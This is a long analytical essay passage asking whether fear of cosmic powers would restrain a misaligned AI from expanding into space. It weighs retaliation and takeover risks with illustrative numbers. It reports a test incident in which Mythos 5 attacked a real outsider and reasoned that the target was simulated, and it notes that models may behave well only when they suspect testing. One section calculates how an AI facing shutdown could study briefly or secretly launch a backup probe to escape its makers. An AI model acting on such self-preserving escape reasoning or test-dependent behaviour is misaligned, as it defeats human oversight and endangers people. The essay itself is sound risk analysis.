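Astronomers argued over an early version of this premise in the 1980s. Tipler (1980), in *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist*, reasoned that a civilization interested in others would build self-replicating probes, which would soon fill the Galaxy. We see no probes, so he concluded that no such civilization exists. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, collects estimates from that period of how long filling the Galaxy would take, which range from 4 million to 300 million years.

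Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that prudent civilizations would refuse to build self-replicating probes. According to Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012), they thought the probes were too much like a virus, dangerous to their makers and to every species they met. *Cosmological thinking* (2010) gives their estimate that, if the number of probes grew exponentially, the descendants of a single probe could turn the whole mass of the Galaxy into copies within 2 million years. Sagan and Newman argued that any species clever enough to build such a probe would foresee this and decide not to build it.

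The 2-million-year figure depends on generous assumptions. If a probe weighs 1,000 tonnes, as Tipler supposed, using up the Galaxy in that time takes about 121 doublings, or one every 16,500 years. But at the 30 kilometres per second that Tipler assumed for a cheap probe, the probes would get only 200 light years from home in 2 million years, leaving most of the Galaxy out of reach. Sagan and Newman also assumed much faster copying than Tipler did. A less extreme figure would still give a prudent species ample reason to worry.

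Others doubted that anyone would pay for a probe. In *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a set of letters in the March 1982 Physics Today, the astronomer Frank Drake accused Tipler of a "readiness to assume the possible to be the inevitable". Drake calculated that a single fast probe would take as much energy as the United States produced in a century. Tipler answered that Drake had overestimated the cost by a factor of a hundred or a thousand, and that a slow probe would cost between $3 billion and $30 billion. Armstrong and Sandberg's later estimate favours Tipler on this point, at least for a civilization that already has industry in space.

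Sagan and Newman's reply, like the restraint argument, assumes that anyone intelligent enough to do the dangerous thing is intelligent enough not to do it. One reader of the Centauri Dreams article objected that nuclear weapons are suicidal too, and humans built tens of thousands of them. People saw the danger and built them anyway, but no one has used one in war since 1945. Building a self-copying probe, however, is much closer to using it than building a nuclear weapon is.

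The other difficulty is that every civilization has to be prudent. Kipping describes a standard objection to explanations of this kind, the "monocultural fallacy" of relying on every civilization to make the same choice. If each civilization independently has a 99 per cent chance of refusing to build the probes, the chance that all refuse is 37 per cent with 100 civilizations and about 0.004 per cent with 1,000.

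One exception is therefore enough to refute Sagan and Newman's claim, unless the refusals have a common cause or somebody deals with the exceptions. Sagan and Newman considered the second possibility and suggested that some civilizations might build machines to hunt self-replicating probes. Those hunters would count as cosmic powers here, and an AI from Earth would have good reason to fear them.

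The restraint argument requires much less agreement than this. It concerns one planet, and perhaps one AI, so it can hold even if any number of civilizations elsewhere are reckless. Only an exception on Earth or aboard the AI's own probes could defeat it.

### Launching before understanding

A system needs very little understanding to copy itself. Jonathan Katz, another Physics Today correspondent, pointed out that we already know a million species of self-reproducing machine, because living things are such machines. Bacteria have spread over the whole Earth without understanding what they were doing. A company might build a mining system that can prospect, refine metal and make more of itself, without giving it any reason to consider who else might want the asteroids.

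Such a system would not be superintelligent, so it would not refute a claim about superintelligence. But it could start an expansion before a wiser AI existed to object. Whether the wiser AI could undo the damage depends on how late it arrived and how fast the spacecraft travelled. Suppose the first system's probes leave at a tenth of the speed of light, and ten years later a better AI sends interceptors at half the speed of light. The interceptors catch up after two and a half years, a little over one light year from the Sun, before the probes have reached any star. If the probes instead travel at half the speed of light and the interceptors at nine-tenths, with the same ten-year delay, the chase lasts 12.5 years and covers more than 11 light years. By then some of the probes could have reached nearby stars and begun to copy themselves.

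A superintelligence might also gain control of such a system before it left the Solar System, since mining and copying among the asteroids would probably take years. The dangerous case is one where the ability to leave comes early and requires few resources. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures make that more plausible for a society with a lot of automated industry, whether or not the automation is intelligent.

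### Knowing and doing

A system that understands the danger may still fail to act accordingly. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, provides evidence of this in present AI systems. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI (2026) reported in October that the attack had caused no real harm.

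Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried to find out why the model attacked. They took the summary of its own work that the model was relying on just before the attack, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Then they either let the model carry on in a simulated environment or asked it directly about the maintainer. When asked, with about four additions, it was more likely than not to answer that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When allowed to carry on, it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

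Five of the six other models in this experiment also often attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would hurt real people. The result depends partly on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

Mythos 5 often avoided the conflict by deciding that its target was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument that the models gave for their beliefs about the maintainer, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. Mythos 5 used these arguments most, and reached that conclusion more often the longer it had been working on the task. The researchers call this a form of "motivated reasoning", probably to finish the job. Anthropic found something similar in its own incidents and describes it as "biased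 reasoning" and "recklessness".

An AI that wanted to settle the stars would find it even easier to deceive itself than Mythos 5 did, since Mythos 5 had to explain away a fair amount of evidence that a person was there. The evidence for cosmic powers is so thin that an AI halfway through a large project could conclude that nobody was watching without making any obvious mistake. It could also conclude that it was in a simulation whose makers wanted it to continue.

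In a second experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver an attack on an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, and Opus 4.8, an older and less capable Anthropic model, in 8 per cent. Among newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 attempted it in 0.3 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer models also suspected far more often that someone was testing their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't say whether the models had become better behaved or better at noticing tests. The uncertainty persists with later models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic reports more test awareness in Mythos 5.2 than in its predecessors, but hardly estimates how this changes what the model does.

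If the newer models behaved better because they suspected a test, they were doing roughly what the restraint argument predicts, holding back because someone might be watching. They would then behave well only while they suspected a test.

This is indirect evidence about a superintelligence. The tests covered only cybersecurity, and the models' training may have rewarded finishing tasks in ways that another training method would avoid. More importantly, the harm fell on other people, and an agent that ignores harm to strangers may still take great care to avoid its own destruction. No one tested whether Mythos 5 would attack if doing so meant losing something it wanted. Still, the study undermines the assumption that a system able to judge an action correctly will act on that judgement, and the more capable of two models from one company behaved much worse.

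### Rivals

Two AIs that both see the danger clearly and act on it without error can still expand recklessly if each gains by going first. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that there are two AIs on Earth and both value resources in proportion to their amount. If both hold back, the cosmic powers let them keep 80 per cent of the resources they could reach, which they share equally. If either expands openly, there is a 30 per cent chance that the powers destroy both. If the powers do nothing, a lone expander gets 90 per cent of those resources and the other AI gets 10 per cent, while two expanders get half each.

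| | B holds back | B expands |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 0.40, B 0.40 | A 0.07, B 0.63 |
| **A expands** | A 0.63, B 0.07 | A 0.35, B 0.35 |

As with the two young AIs in the discussion of decision theory, each does better by expanding, whatever the other does. If the other holds back, expanding yields 0.63 instead of 0.40, and if the other expands, it yields 0.35 instead of 0.07. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both expand and get 0.35 each, although both would have preferred the 0.40 they would have got if both had held back.

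A single dominant AI with the same goal and beliefs would instead hold back, because it would get 0.80 by holding back and 0.70 by expanding. The danger is the same, but the single AI has no rival to lose territory to, so it keeps everything that restraint preserves.

With these shares, expansion is better for everyone if the risk of retaliation is below 20 per cent, and even a single AI would expand. Between 20 and about 56 per cent, the two rivals face the dilemma. Above that, each does better to hold back if the other does, so mutual restraint is stable if they trust each other. At a risk of 70 per cent, for example, A should hold back if it thinks B is at least 48 per cent likely to do so. But if A is sure that B will expand, A should expand too, however great the risk, because any retaliation would hit both of them anyway.

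That last result changes if the powers can tell the two AIs apart, destroy only those that expand, and let a survivor that held back keep the whole 80 per cent. A should then hold back even when B expands, provided the risk is above one in three. Above 56 per cent, both hold back whatever they expect of each other. Between those figures, each would like to be the only one to expand. Powers that want restraint from a planet with several AIs should therefore punish selectively, but from 200 light years away they might see only that something had left the Solar System.

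The temptation to take more grows with the number of rivals. If ten AIs share the permitted 80 per cent, each gets 8 per cent by holding back. An AI that alone refused to hold back could still take 90 per cent, so only a risk above 91 per cent would deter it.

The rivals could both hold back if going first brought a smaller advantage. At a 30 per cent risk, A has no reason to abandon restraint alone if B can respond quickly enough to keep A's share below 57 per cent. Two ships that leave the same planet at the same speed a day apart will arrive everywhere a day apart, so the first ship's advantage depends on whether it can build defences in that day. If it needs years, an AI that watches its rival closely and keeps its own ships ready can remove most of the gain from going first. But the rival might mistake those ready ships for preparations to go first.

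The AIs might also agree to inspect each other's minds or merge into one AI, or they might hold back because they reason alike. These are real possibilities for superintelligences, and AIs on one planet can negotiate far more easily than civilizations separated by centuries of travel. But the agreement has to be in place before anyone can launch, and it has to include every AI that could launch.

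One AI may win, and it could do so by disabling its rivals on Earth without sending anything into space. Watchers who care only about expansion would then have no reason to object. After that, the dilemma would disappear as long as the winner could prevent new rivals from arising and control its own copies.

### Selection for speed

The researcher Jim Buhler has proposed that competition works against restraint on a much larger scale. Some civilizations, or factions within one, will care more than others about spreading fast, and those that put expansion first should end up with most of the universe. Buhler offered this as an objection to Vinding's quiet expansionists, which he expects to spread more slowly because they spend some of their resources on caution and hiding. Small differences in speed could matter, since a civilization that travels 10 per cent faster than its neighbour settles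 33 per cent more space.

Vinding doesn't see why quiet expanders should be slower than loud ones. Both might reach the highest speed physics allows, and building huge visible structures takes resources away from the frontier just as caution does. An army racing to occupy empty land would send light scouts ahead before it built anything large. Buhler accepts that the effect shrinks greatly if everyone can easily reach the maximum speed. His argument assumes that they can't, and that speed therefore depends on how many resources a civilization is willing to devote to it, but he says he doesn't remember considering whether this assumption is justified.

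Buhler also allows that quiet civilizations might destroy loud ones, in which case selection would favour the quiet ones. The restraint argument is about this possibility. Selection favours fast, visible expansion only where nobody punishes it, so an AI that used Buhler's argument to conclude it was safe would already be assuming that no one will stop it. Selection also requires variation. It may explain who owns most of the universe after billions of years, but it puts no pressure on a single AI whose copies all want the same thing and keep to the same plan.

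### Probes that drift

But copies can change. Gregory Benford, a physicist and science fiction writer, warned in his letter to Physics Today that self-reproducing machines would mutate as life does, because no template can be copied perfectly and cosmic rays would damage it on the way. Their motivations might change, or they might even return to attack their makers. He expected a wise society to keep its probes within a few hundred parsecs of home (roughly a thousand light years). Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj wrote in the same issue that some probes would eventually cannibalise others, because a finished machine is a richer source of parts than raw rock.

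*Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) reports Tipler's answer to this, which is that evolution has no foresight, whereas engineers would design these machines carefully. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose each time a probe copies its instructions, it has a one in a million chance of an error that removes the limit on its expansion. A million probes that each copy themselves once per generation would produce about one such defect every generation. If each probe carries three sets of instructions and follows the majority, two sets have to fail together, and the chance drops to about 3 in a trillion. With five sets, it is about 1 in 10¹⁷. The million probes could then replace themselves for a million generations with only a 1 in 100,000 chance of a single defect.

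This works only if the errors are independent and the machinery that counts the votes is sound. Kowald (2016) focuses on the machinery in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, arguing that parts made with limited accuracy make slightly worse parts, and that these errors compound until the probes break down. With finite resources and lifespans, he says, even the best design fails this way, so each civilization would have only a small sphere of probes around it. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) replies that a probe can avoid this build-up of errors by preserving its instructions and manufacturing standards, and that expansion continues as long as probes copy themselves faster than they fail.

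If Kowald is right, runaway expansion eventually stops. That should somewhat reassure distant civilizations, but not an AI whose neighbours are inside the sphere the probes would reach before then. A defect that breaks a probe disappears with it, but one that only removes the limit on copying gets passed on. If a normal probe makes one replacement, but a defective probe and its descendants each make two copies, the defective line reaches about a trillion after 40 generations.

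An AI could instead build in a fixed limit on how many times its probes can copy themselves. A biologist commenting on the Centauri Dreams article gave the example of human body cells, which can typically divide about 40 times, enough for roughly a trillion cells. But such limits can fail, and cancer cells keep dividing past theirs. Another option is to hunt down stray probes, but the *Slingshot Dynamics* paper notes that a hunter with the same top speed as its prey would have a hard time catching it. *Technosignatures* uses the standard predator-prey equations to model probes that prey on other probes. In this model, the two populations rise and fall in cycles instead of dying out. If both take about 1,000 years to reproduce, a cycle lasts about 6,300 years. Intelligent hunters that coordinated their searches might do better than the equations suggest.

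Ivliev expects an AI capable of strategy to see uncontrolled copying as a major risk and to replicate slowly, in a way it can audit. That is sensible, and it seems achievable for a superintelligence if its probes only need to follow fixed instructions, but it is harder if they have to think. Drake pointed out that a probe must be able to work with materials nobody could predict before it arrived, and deciding whether a distant system belongs to someone takes even more judgement.

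Copies that can think for themselves may act differently even if they were copied perfectly. Imagine 1,000 identical probes, each ordered to expand openly only if it concludes that nobody is watching. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of concluding this wrongly, at least one almost certainly will. The AI could require the probes to ask permission first, but a probe 1,000 light years away would wait 2,000 years for an answer. An AI that wants reliable restraint therefore has to send probes too simple to reconsider their orders, accept very long delays, or send very few probes.

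### An AI in a hurry

An AI that is secure on Earth can wait a very long time before it expands and lose little, because only a tiny share of the reachable galaxies moves out of reach each year. Waiting is much riskier for an AI that humans may switch off or retrain. If it has a 10 per cent chance each year of losing its ability to act, a year's delay reduces its expected gains by 10 per cent, about 500 million times more than the loss from galaxies moving out of reach.

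Suppose that open expansion carries a 30 per cent risk of retaliation, that careful study would remove this risk, and that leaving at once would put the AI beyond human control. Suppose also that the AI has a 10 per cent chance of being stopped in each year it stays to study. If it leaves now, it has a 70 per cent chance of avoiding retaliation. If it studies for three years first, it has a 73 per cent chance of still being free to act. After four years the chance falls to 66 per cent, so it would study for three years at most. If the annual chance of being stopped were 1 per cent, it could study for about 35 years.

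| Annual chance that humans stop the AI | Longest worthwhile study if the risk is 30% | Longest worthwhile study if the risk is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 3 years | about 3.5 days |
| 1% | about 35 years | about 5 weeks |

The right-hand column uses Vinding's rough figure for hidden visitors. An AI with nothing to fear from humans would wait more than a million years to remove a danger of that size. An AI that expected humans to stop it soon would think about the question for a few days, and might learn nothing about watchers in that time.

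A true superintelligence may never need to hurry, because if it could easily defeat humanity, its annual chance of being stopped would be close to zero. An earlier system that could get a probe launched but couldn't yet protect itself would have more reason to hurry. Such a system would probably depend on rockets and factories that humans run, which would make a large, open expansion difficult. Humans could also give it less reason to hurry, for instance by promising to store it instead of deleting it, if it believed them.

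The AI could gain time to study by first sending a small hidden probe as a backup. If the probe had a 90 per cent chance of carrying on the AI's work, including the study, the AI would lose only a tenth as much by being switched off. With a 10 per cent annual chance of being stopped and a retaliation risk of 1 in 1,000, it would then be worth studying for up to about five weeks instead of three and a half days. With a retaliation risk of 30 per cent, the AI could study for as long as it liked, because even being switched off would leave it with an expected value of 0.90, against 0.70 for leaving at once. But any watchers already in the Solar System might see a secret launch by an AI trying to escape its makers as worse than an open one. The probe would also leave with only what the AI had learned about cosmic powers by then. The AI could radio better instructions to the probe later, but only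 if it survived long enough to send them.

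## Comparing the retaliation risk from aligned and misaligned AI

A misaligned AI could fail to foresee the danger, gamble on it, misjudge what the powers want, or lose control of its own copies. An aligned AI could do the same, so the fifth premise requires a comparison. The added retaliation cost is the expected loss from retaliation if the AI is misaligned, minus the same loss if it is aligned:

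added retaliation cost = *h* × (*m* × *L*ₘ − *a* × *L*ₐ)

Here *h* is the chance that there are powers that punish open expansion, *m* and *a* are the chances that a misaligned and an aligned AI expand openly, and *L*ₘ and *L*ₐ are what a strike would destroy in each case. The formula assumes that such powers punish every open expansion and nothing else.

### A worked comparison

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 per cent chance that such powers exist, that an aligned AI expands openly 20 per cent of the time, and that a strike kills all humans whichever AI provoked it. The risk of retaliation is then 0.20 per cent with an aligned AI. If a misaligned AI expands openly 90 per cent of the time, the risk is 0.90 per cent, so misalignment adds 0.70 percentage points.

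If the restraint argument is right, a 90 per cent chance of open expansion is far too high for misaligned AIs, because capable ones would hold back. Suppose 70 per cent of misaligned AIs are capable and cautious, and expand openly only 10 per cent of the time, while the other 30 per cent are crude and expand openly 90 per cent of the time. The chance that a misaligned AI expands openly is then 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 34 per cent. The retaliation risk falls to 0.34 per cent, of which misalignment adds only 0.14 percentage points. Crude AIs account for 0.27 of the 0.34 points, or about four fifths.

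With these numbers, the restraint argument is right that misalignment adds little to the risk of retaliation and that crude expansion causes most of it. The next table changes one number at a time.

| Input (original value) | Lower value | Added cost, in points | Higher value | Added cost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of punishing powers (1%) | 0.1% | 0.014 | 10% | 1.4 |
| Aligned AI expands openly (20%) | 5% | 0.29 | 50% | −0.16 |
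| Share of misaligned AIs that are crude (30%) | 10% | −0.02 | 60% | 0.38 |
| Cautious AI expands openly (10%) | 1% | 0.08 | 50% | 0.42 |
| Crude AI expands openly (90%) | 50% | 0.02 | 100% | 0.17 |

The chance that punishing powers exist has the largest effect on the size of the difference in retaliation risk between aligned and misaligned AI. It can't change which risk is greater, because it multiplies both equally. That depends mostly on how aligned AIs behave and how many misaligned ones are crude. Misalignment reduces the risk of retaliation if an aligned AI expands openly more than 34 per cent of the time, or if fewer than one in eight misaligned AIs are crude.

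The figure for cautious AIs is the hardest to defend. An AI with a resource-hungry goal would not give up a tenth of the reachable universe to avoid a 1 per cent danger, even one it saw clearly. It might wait or expand quietly, but it might also gamble. If half of the capable AIs gamble, and those expand openly 90 per cent of the time, the average rate of open expansion among capable AIs rises to 50 per cent and misalignment adds 0.42 points. Crude AIs then account for only 44 per cent of the risk from misaligned AI, and the rest comes from AIs that understood the danger and accepted it.

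### What humans still have to lose

The comparison so far assumes that a retaliatory strike would harm humans equally whichever AI provoked it. But a misaligned AI might kill them long before any cosmic power reacts, as happens in the story told in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* that the AI in the story might meet aliens hundreds of millions of years later, far from Earth. By then, retaliation could not harm anyone alive today.

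If humans survive misalignment only 10 per cent of the time, they lose 0.34 × 0.1 = 0.034 points to retaliation after misalignment, compared with 0.20 after alignment. The added loss from retaliation is then −0.166 points, so misalignment appears to reduce the danger. With the other numbers unchanged, the added loss is negative whenever humans have less than a 59 per cent chance of surviving misalignment.

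This does not make misalignment better for humans. Retaliation adds less to their risk of dying only because the AI has probably killed them already. The total chance that they perish, from the AI or from retaliation, is 90.034 per cent with a misaligned AI and 0.20 per cent with an aligned one. If the powers were certain to exist, the totals would be 93.4 and 20 per cent.

The reversal also depends on when the powers strike, whom they aim at and whose losses count.

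Watchers in the Solar System might attack as soon as they saw an AI preparing to leave, before it had harmed anyone. If every strike came that early, the risk to humans from retaliation after misalignment would be the full 0.34 points, and misalignment would again add 0.14 points. The total chance that humans perish would still be 90.034 per cent, because most of the people killed by an early strike would otherwise have died in the takeover, and would lose only the time before it. A strike that destroyed the AI but spared humans would save them from the takeover.

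Bostrom suggests that cosmic norms might cover how a civilization develops superintelligence as well as the result. Powers that cared about this might treat people who recklessly built a misaligned AI more harshly than people who took care and made a mistake. Bostrom also notes that if our world is a simulation, it may be possible to continue the lives of people who have died. Simulators could therefore punish people the AI had already killed, and the punishment could be worse than death. Nobody knows whether cosmic powers would be just, so they might also hold everyone on Earth responsible for the decisions of a few companies.

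**Other civilizations.** A war between an AI and a cosmic power could destroy bystanders, and their losses don't depend on whether humans are still alive. Suppose each strike also harms others *W* times as much as the death of all humans would harm us. The added harm is then 0.34 × (0.1 + *W*) − 0.20 × (1 + *W*) points, which is positive if *W* is more than about 1.2. But concern for others could also be a reason to welcome retaliation. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that a resource-hungry AI would rip apart the stars of young alien civilizations and leave no room for anyone else. If so, a power that stopped the AI might save more lives than it took.

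### Would a misaligned AI leave anyone alive?

In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that it is "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone", probably because it consumes the Earth for resources. They don't claim certainty, and compare their book's title to shouting at a friend not to drink poison. If they are right, the comparison between aligned and misaligned AI almost certainly reverses.

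Humans need very little of the Sun's energy, but Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that an AI would leave them that energy only if it wanted to. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors could leave a gap for Earth by giving up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of its energy. Yudkowsky compares this to Bernard Arnault's fortune, which he puts at $170 billion. The same share of it would be $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it.

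Yudkowsky doesn't expect trade to save humans either. In his example, two countries exchange hot dogs and buns. The more efficient country saves one hour of work in 26 and the other saves five in 50, so both gain. But the calculation assumes that both countries go on existing, so it doesn't show that the stronger one gains more from trading than from taking the weaker one's land. For a superintelligence, the equivalent would be taking the sunlight humans depend on.

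Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* accepts that an AI with no reason to keep humans alive would kill them, but expects most AIs to have some reason. Training might leave an AI caring slightly about humans, or aliens or simulators might reward it for sparing them. A slight reason could be enough, because keeping humans alive would probably slow the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of its eventual resources. Many people might still die in the takeover itself. The notes estimate that if misaligned AIs take over, an average of about half of all people would die, and the chance of human extinction is about 25 per cent.

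These two estimates fall on opposite sides of the 59 per cent threshold. If the concern is humanity's survival, the chance is 75 per cent, and misalignment adds 0.34 × 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.055 points. If every life counts equally, half of them remain to be lost, and the result is −0.03. If the concern is humanity's long-term future, the result is probably negative even if nobody dies, because retaliation can take much less from people who have already permanently lost control of that future. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, found permanent loss of control far more likely than extinction, after comparing AI with other sets of events it might resemble.

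Redwood Research calls its notes low-effort and very speculative. One reader put the chance that an AI would care about humans even slightly at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, with most of that chance coming from possible trade with aliens. This reader saw powerful aliens as humanity's best hope after a takeover. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either relatively few deaths or complete extinction, because humans would fight back and would be unlikely to die just as a side effect of rapid industrial growth.

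An argument from biology is more optimistic. Humans protect bees because bees are useful, avoid jellyfish because that is easier than exterminating them, and hardly think about plankton. A misaligned AI might likewise find humans useful, easy to avoid or irrelevant. Greater abilities would make it easier for the AI to cooperate with humans or avoid them, as well as to kill them. But humans have also wiped out many rainforest species, without wishing them harm, because they wanted the land. An AI that wanted all the matter it could reach would have the same motive everywhere.

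A review in Lawfare concludes that Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. The optimists have not settled these questions either, so a 10 per cent chance of survival is one reasonable guess among many.

The average chance of survival may also be misleading, because the AIs most likely to provoke retaliation are probably the most dangerous to humans. Redwood Research expects an AI's slight concern for humans to fail to protect them if the AI is impatient, makes mistakes, or is in an industrial race that the competitors can't agree to slow. The same conditions lead to crude expansion. Suppose humans survive 60 per cent of the time with a cautious AI and 10 per cent of the time with a crude one, for an average of 45 per cent. Using that average,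 the loss to humans from retaliation after misalignment would be about 0.15 points. But most retaliation follows crude expansion, which humans are less likely to survive. Multiplying the retaliation risk from each kind of AI by the matching chance of survival gives the correct figure of 0.07 × 0.6 + 0.27 × 0.1, or about 0.07 points.

### Does alignment bring caution?

The comparison assumed that an aligned AI would expand openly only 20 per cent of the time. But an aligned AI has the goals its makers intended, which may include expansion. In one ending of AI 2027, a widely read scenario about the future of AI, developers succeed in making a safer AI. *Colonialism in space* describes that AI as filling the universe with "utopian colony worlds populated by Americans and their allies", and adds that the scenario simply assumes there are no aliens.

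If the AI does what people tell it, whether it expands openly depends on whether they want it to and whether they listen to warnings. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that they want open expansion, and a one in three chance that they then go ahead after the AI has explained the danger. Together these give the 20 per cent chance of open expansion in the example. If they are twice as likely to ignore the warning, that chance rises to 40 per cent, and the added loss from retaliation becomes −0.06 points, even if everyone survives misalignment. Rival governments with obedient AIs could also race each other into space, just as rival AIs could.

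An AI might instead share human values and act on its own judgement. Bostrom thinks human values are satiable, which would make such an AI cautious, but people who make plans for the universe may have values that aren't. Anyone who believes that each additional happy life adds as much value as the last has a goal that, like making paperclips, can always use more resources. Soares makes a similar point in a parable that he and Yudkowsky include in their answer about non-human values. An engineer in it says that humans would turn galaxy after galaxy into happy civilizations, and would never decide they had enough of them to spare a galaxy for titanium cubes.

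There is better reason to expect caution from an aligned AI because its enemies can threaten something it cares about. A misaligned AI with backups around other stars might lose little if a strike destroyed Earth, but an AI that wanted humans to live would lose what it valued most. An aligned AI would therefore hold back in some cases where a misaligned one would gamble. Its makers could also change its instructions if they learned more about the danger. These advantages disappear if the AI or its makers don't take cosmic powers seriously.

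An aligned AI could also offend the powers by caring too much about humans. Bostrom writes that focusing exclusively on the welfare of humans and other terrestrial beings may be objectionable and unwise. *What can we say about the cosmic host* reports early test results in which language models stayed centred on humans even when their instructions encouraged a wider view. An AI trained to serve people might do the same.

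The powers' preference between the two kinds of AI might depend on their own origins. If alignment failures tend to produce resource-hungry AIs with many competing goals, Bostrom thinks the cosmic host may prefer that humans solve alignment. But if such failures nearly always produce the same goal, and most members of the host are themselves misaligned AIs, the host might welcome another AI that shares that goal. It would then have less reason to punish that AI for expanding than to punish one working for humans. This possibility is remote, but it is one way *h* could differ between aligned and misaligned AI.

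### Fear of the strong and kindness to the weak

Even an AI that always held back from provoking cosmic powers could kill every human, because it would be holding back only from those able to hurt it, and humans would not be able to. *What can we say about the cosmic host* distinguishes norms, which last because many parties expect each other to keep them, from domination, where a rule holds only because a stronger party can easily impose it. An AI that obeyed out of fear would be submitting to domination, and could dominate anyone weaker without being inconsistent.

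Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, explain how an AI's surroundings might change its goals. An AI far stronger than everyone around it need not worry about how others treat it, so it keeps its goals. An AI that faces a few agents strong enough to affect it may rewrite its goals to gain their trust, if they can partly see what it wants. If an AI from Earth were much stronger than humans but much weaker than cosmic powers, it would rewrite its goals to suit the powers, and humans would benefit only if the powers cared about them.

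In their story, a paperclip maximizer becomes kind to people only because it fears them. When it is about as intelligent as its programmers, it realises that they will probably switch it off and won't believe a mere promise. So it changes its goals to value their wishes as much as paperclips, and it keeps these goals even when it can overpower humanity. An AI that became stronger than humans before they could threaten it would have no such reason to change.

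*Game theory effect of potential alien civilizations on AI* argues that a possible alien threat gives an AI a reason to work with humans. It relies on three claims: faster technological progress now improves the odds of surviving hostile aliens later, biological and artificial minds have complementary strengths, and how the two treat each other now has a permanent effect on how much they can trust each other. The claim about complementary strengths is doubtful for a superintelligence. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that a sufficiently capable AI would take humans apart once it could use their atoms to make better trading partners. Many horses are still alive after losing their economic use because some people enjoy having them around, but making an AI feel that way about humans is itself an alignment problem.

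Restraint in space could even make an AI more dangerous to humans, because an AI that could expect nothing from other stars would have more reason to use everything in the Solar System. If it stayed there to avoid retaliation, the sunlight that falls on Earth would be 4.5 parts in 10 billion of its energy, a share at least 10²¹ times as large as if it controlled every reachable star. Earth also contains about 1/450 of the mass of the Sun's planets.

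### What follows for a planner

Someone deciding how much effort to put into alignment should give the added risk of retaliation very little weight. Suppose a research programme lowers the chance of misalignment by 10 percentage points. If humans survive misalignment 10 per cent of the time, the programme lowers the chance that a misaligned AI kills them by 9 points. It also raises the chance that they die through retaliation, since they are more likely to be alive when the powers strike, but only by about 0.017 points, which is less than one five-hundredth of the reduction.

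Humans would be more likely to survive with a misaligned AI than with an aligned one only under extreme assumptions. Given Redwood Research's 25 per cent chance of extinction after a takeover, an aligned AI would have to expand openly 90 per cent of the time, and the chance that punishing powers exist would have to be above about 39 per cent. Even then, the sensible response would be to stop the aligned AI from expanding openly, which would be much easier than surviving a hostile AI.

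A planner who wants to reduce retaliation itself should therefore pay attention to aligned AI. If alignment and misalignment are equally likely, the overall chance that humans die through retaliation is (0.20 + 0.034) / 2, or about 0.117 per cent, and 85 per cent of that comes from aligned AI. Halving an aligned AI's chance of open expansion would reduce the total by 0.05 percentage points. Halving the share of misaligned AIs that are crude would reduce it by only 0.006 points, because few humans would survive to benefit. If strikes come early, though, the two measures would have similar effects, reducing the total by 0.05 and 0.06 points respectively.

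A ban on launching self-replicating probes until people had studied the danger would apply both to a government with an obedient superintelligence and to a company with a crude mining system. A short delay puts hardly any galaxies out of reach, so people would lose little by waiting, provided that it covered everyone able to launch. The ban would not restrain a misaligned superintelligence that had already escaped human control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that preparing for advanced AI means more than aligning it. Deciding who may settle space, and when, is one example of this further preparation.

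A planner who tried to follow the cosmic host's wishes would still have time for safety work, though some readers might take Bostrom's manuscript as a reason to hurry. Bostrom suggests that the host would dislike delays that make it much more likely that humans never build a superintelligence. But he also thinks the host may prefer humans to solve alignment first, if that doesn't raise the risk of never building one and the resulting AI is friendly enough to the host. He worries much less about a leading developer pausing for six months to check its safety measures than about a worldwide moratorium that might become permanent. The host's wishes are guesswork, whereas the danger from a misaligned AI does not depend on whether a host exists.

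The probabilities in these examples are only illustrative. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI will kill humanity. The odds that cosmic powers exist are even harder to estimate. A planner can still ask which decisions would change if the numbers were different. The case for alignment is almost the same whether misalignment raises the risk of retaliation by 0.14 points or lowers it by 0.17.

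The restraint argument could do harm if people took it as a reason to neglect alignment. A developer under pressure to release a system might hear that a capable AI will restrain itself and conclude that it is safe. In the example, if this raised the chance of misalignment by one percentage point, the chance that an AI would kill everyone would rise by 0.9 points, which is more than four times the entire risk of retaliation from an aligned AI.
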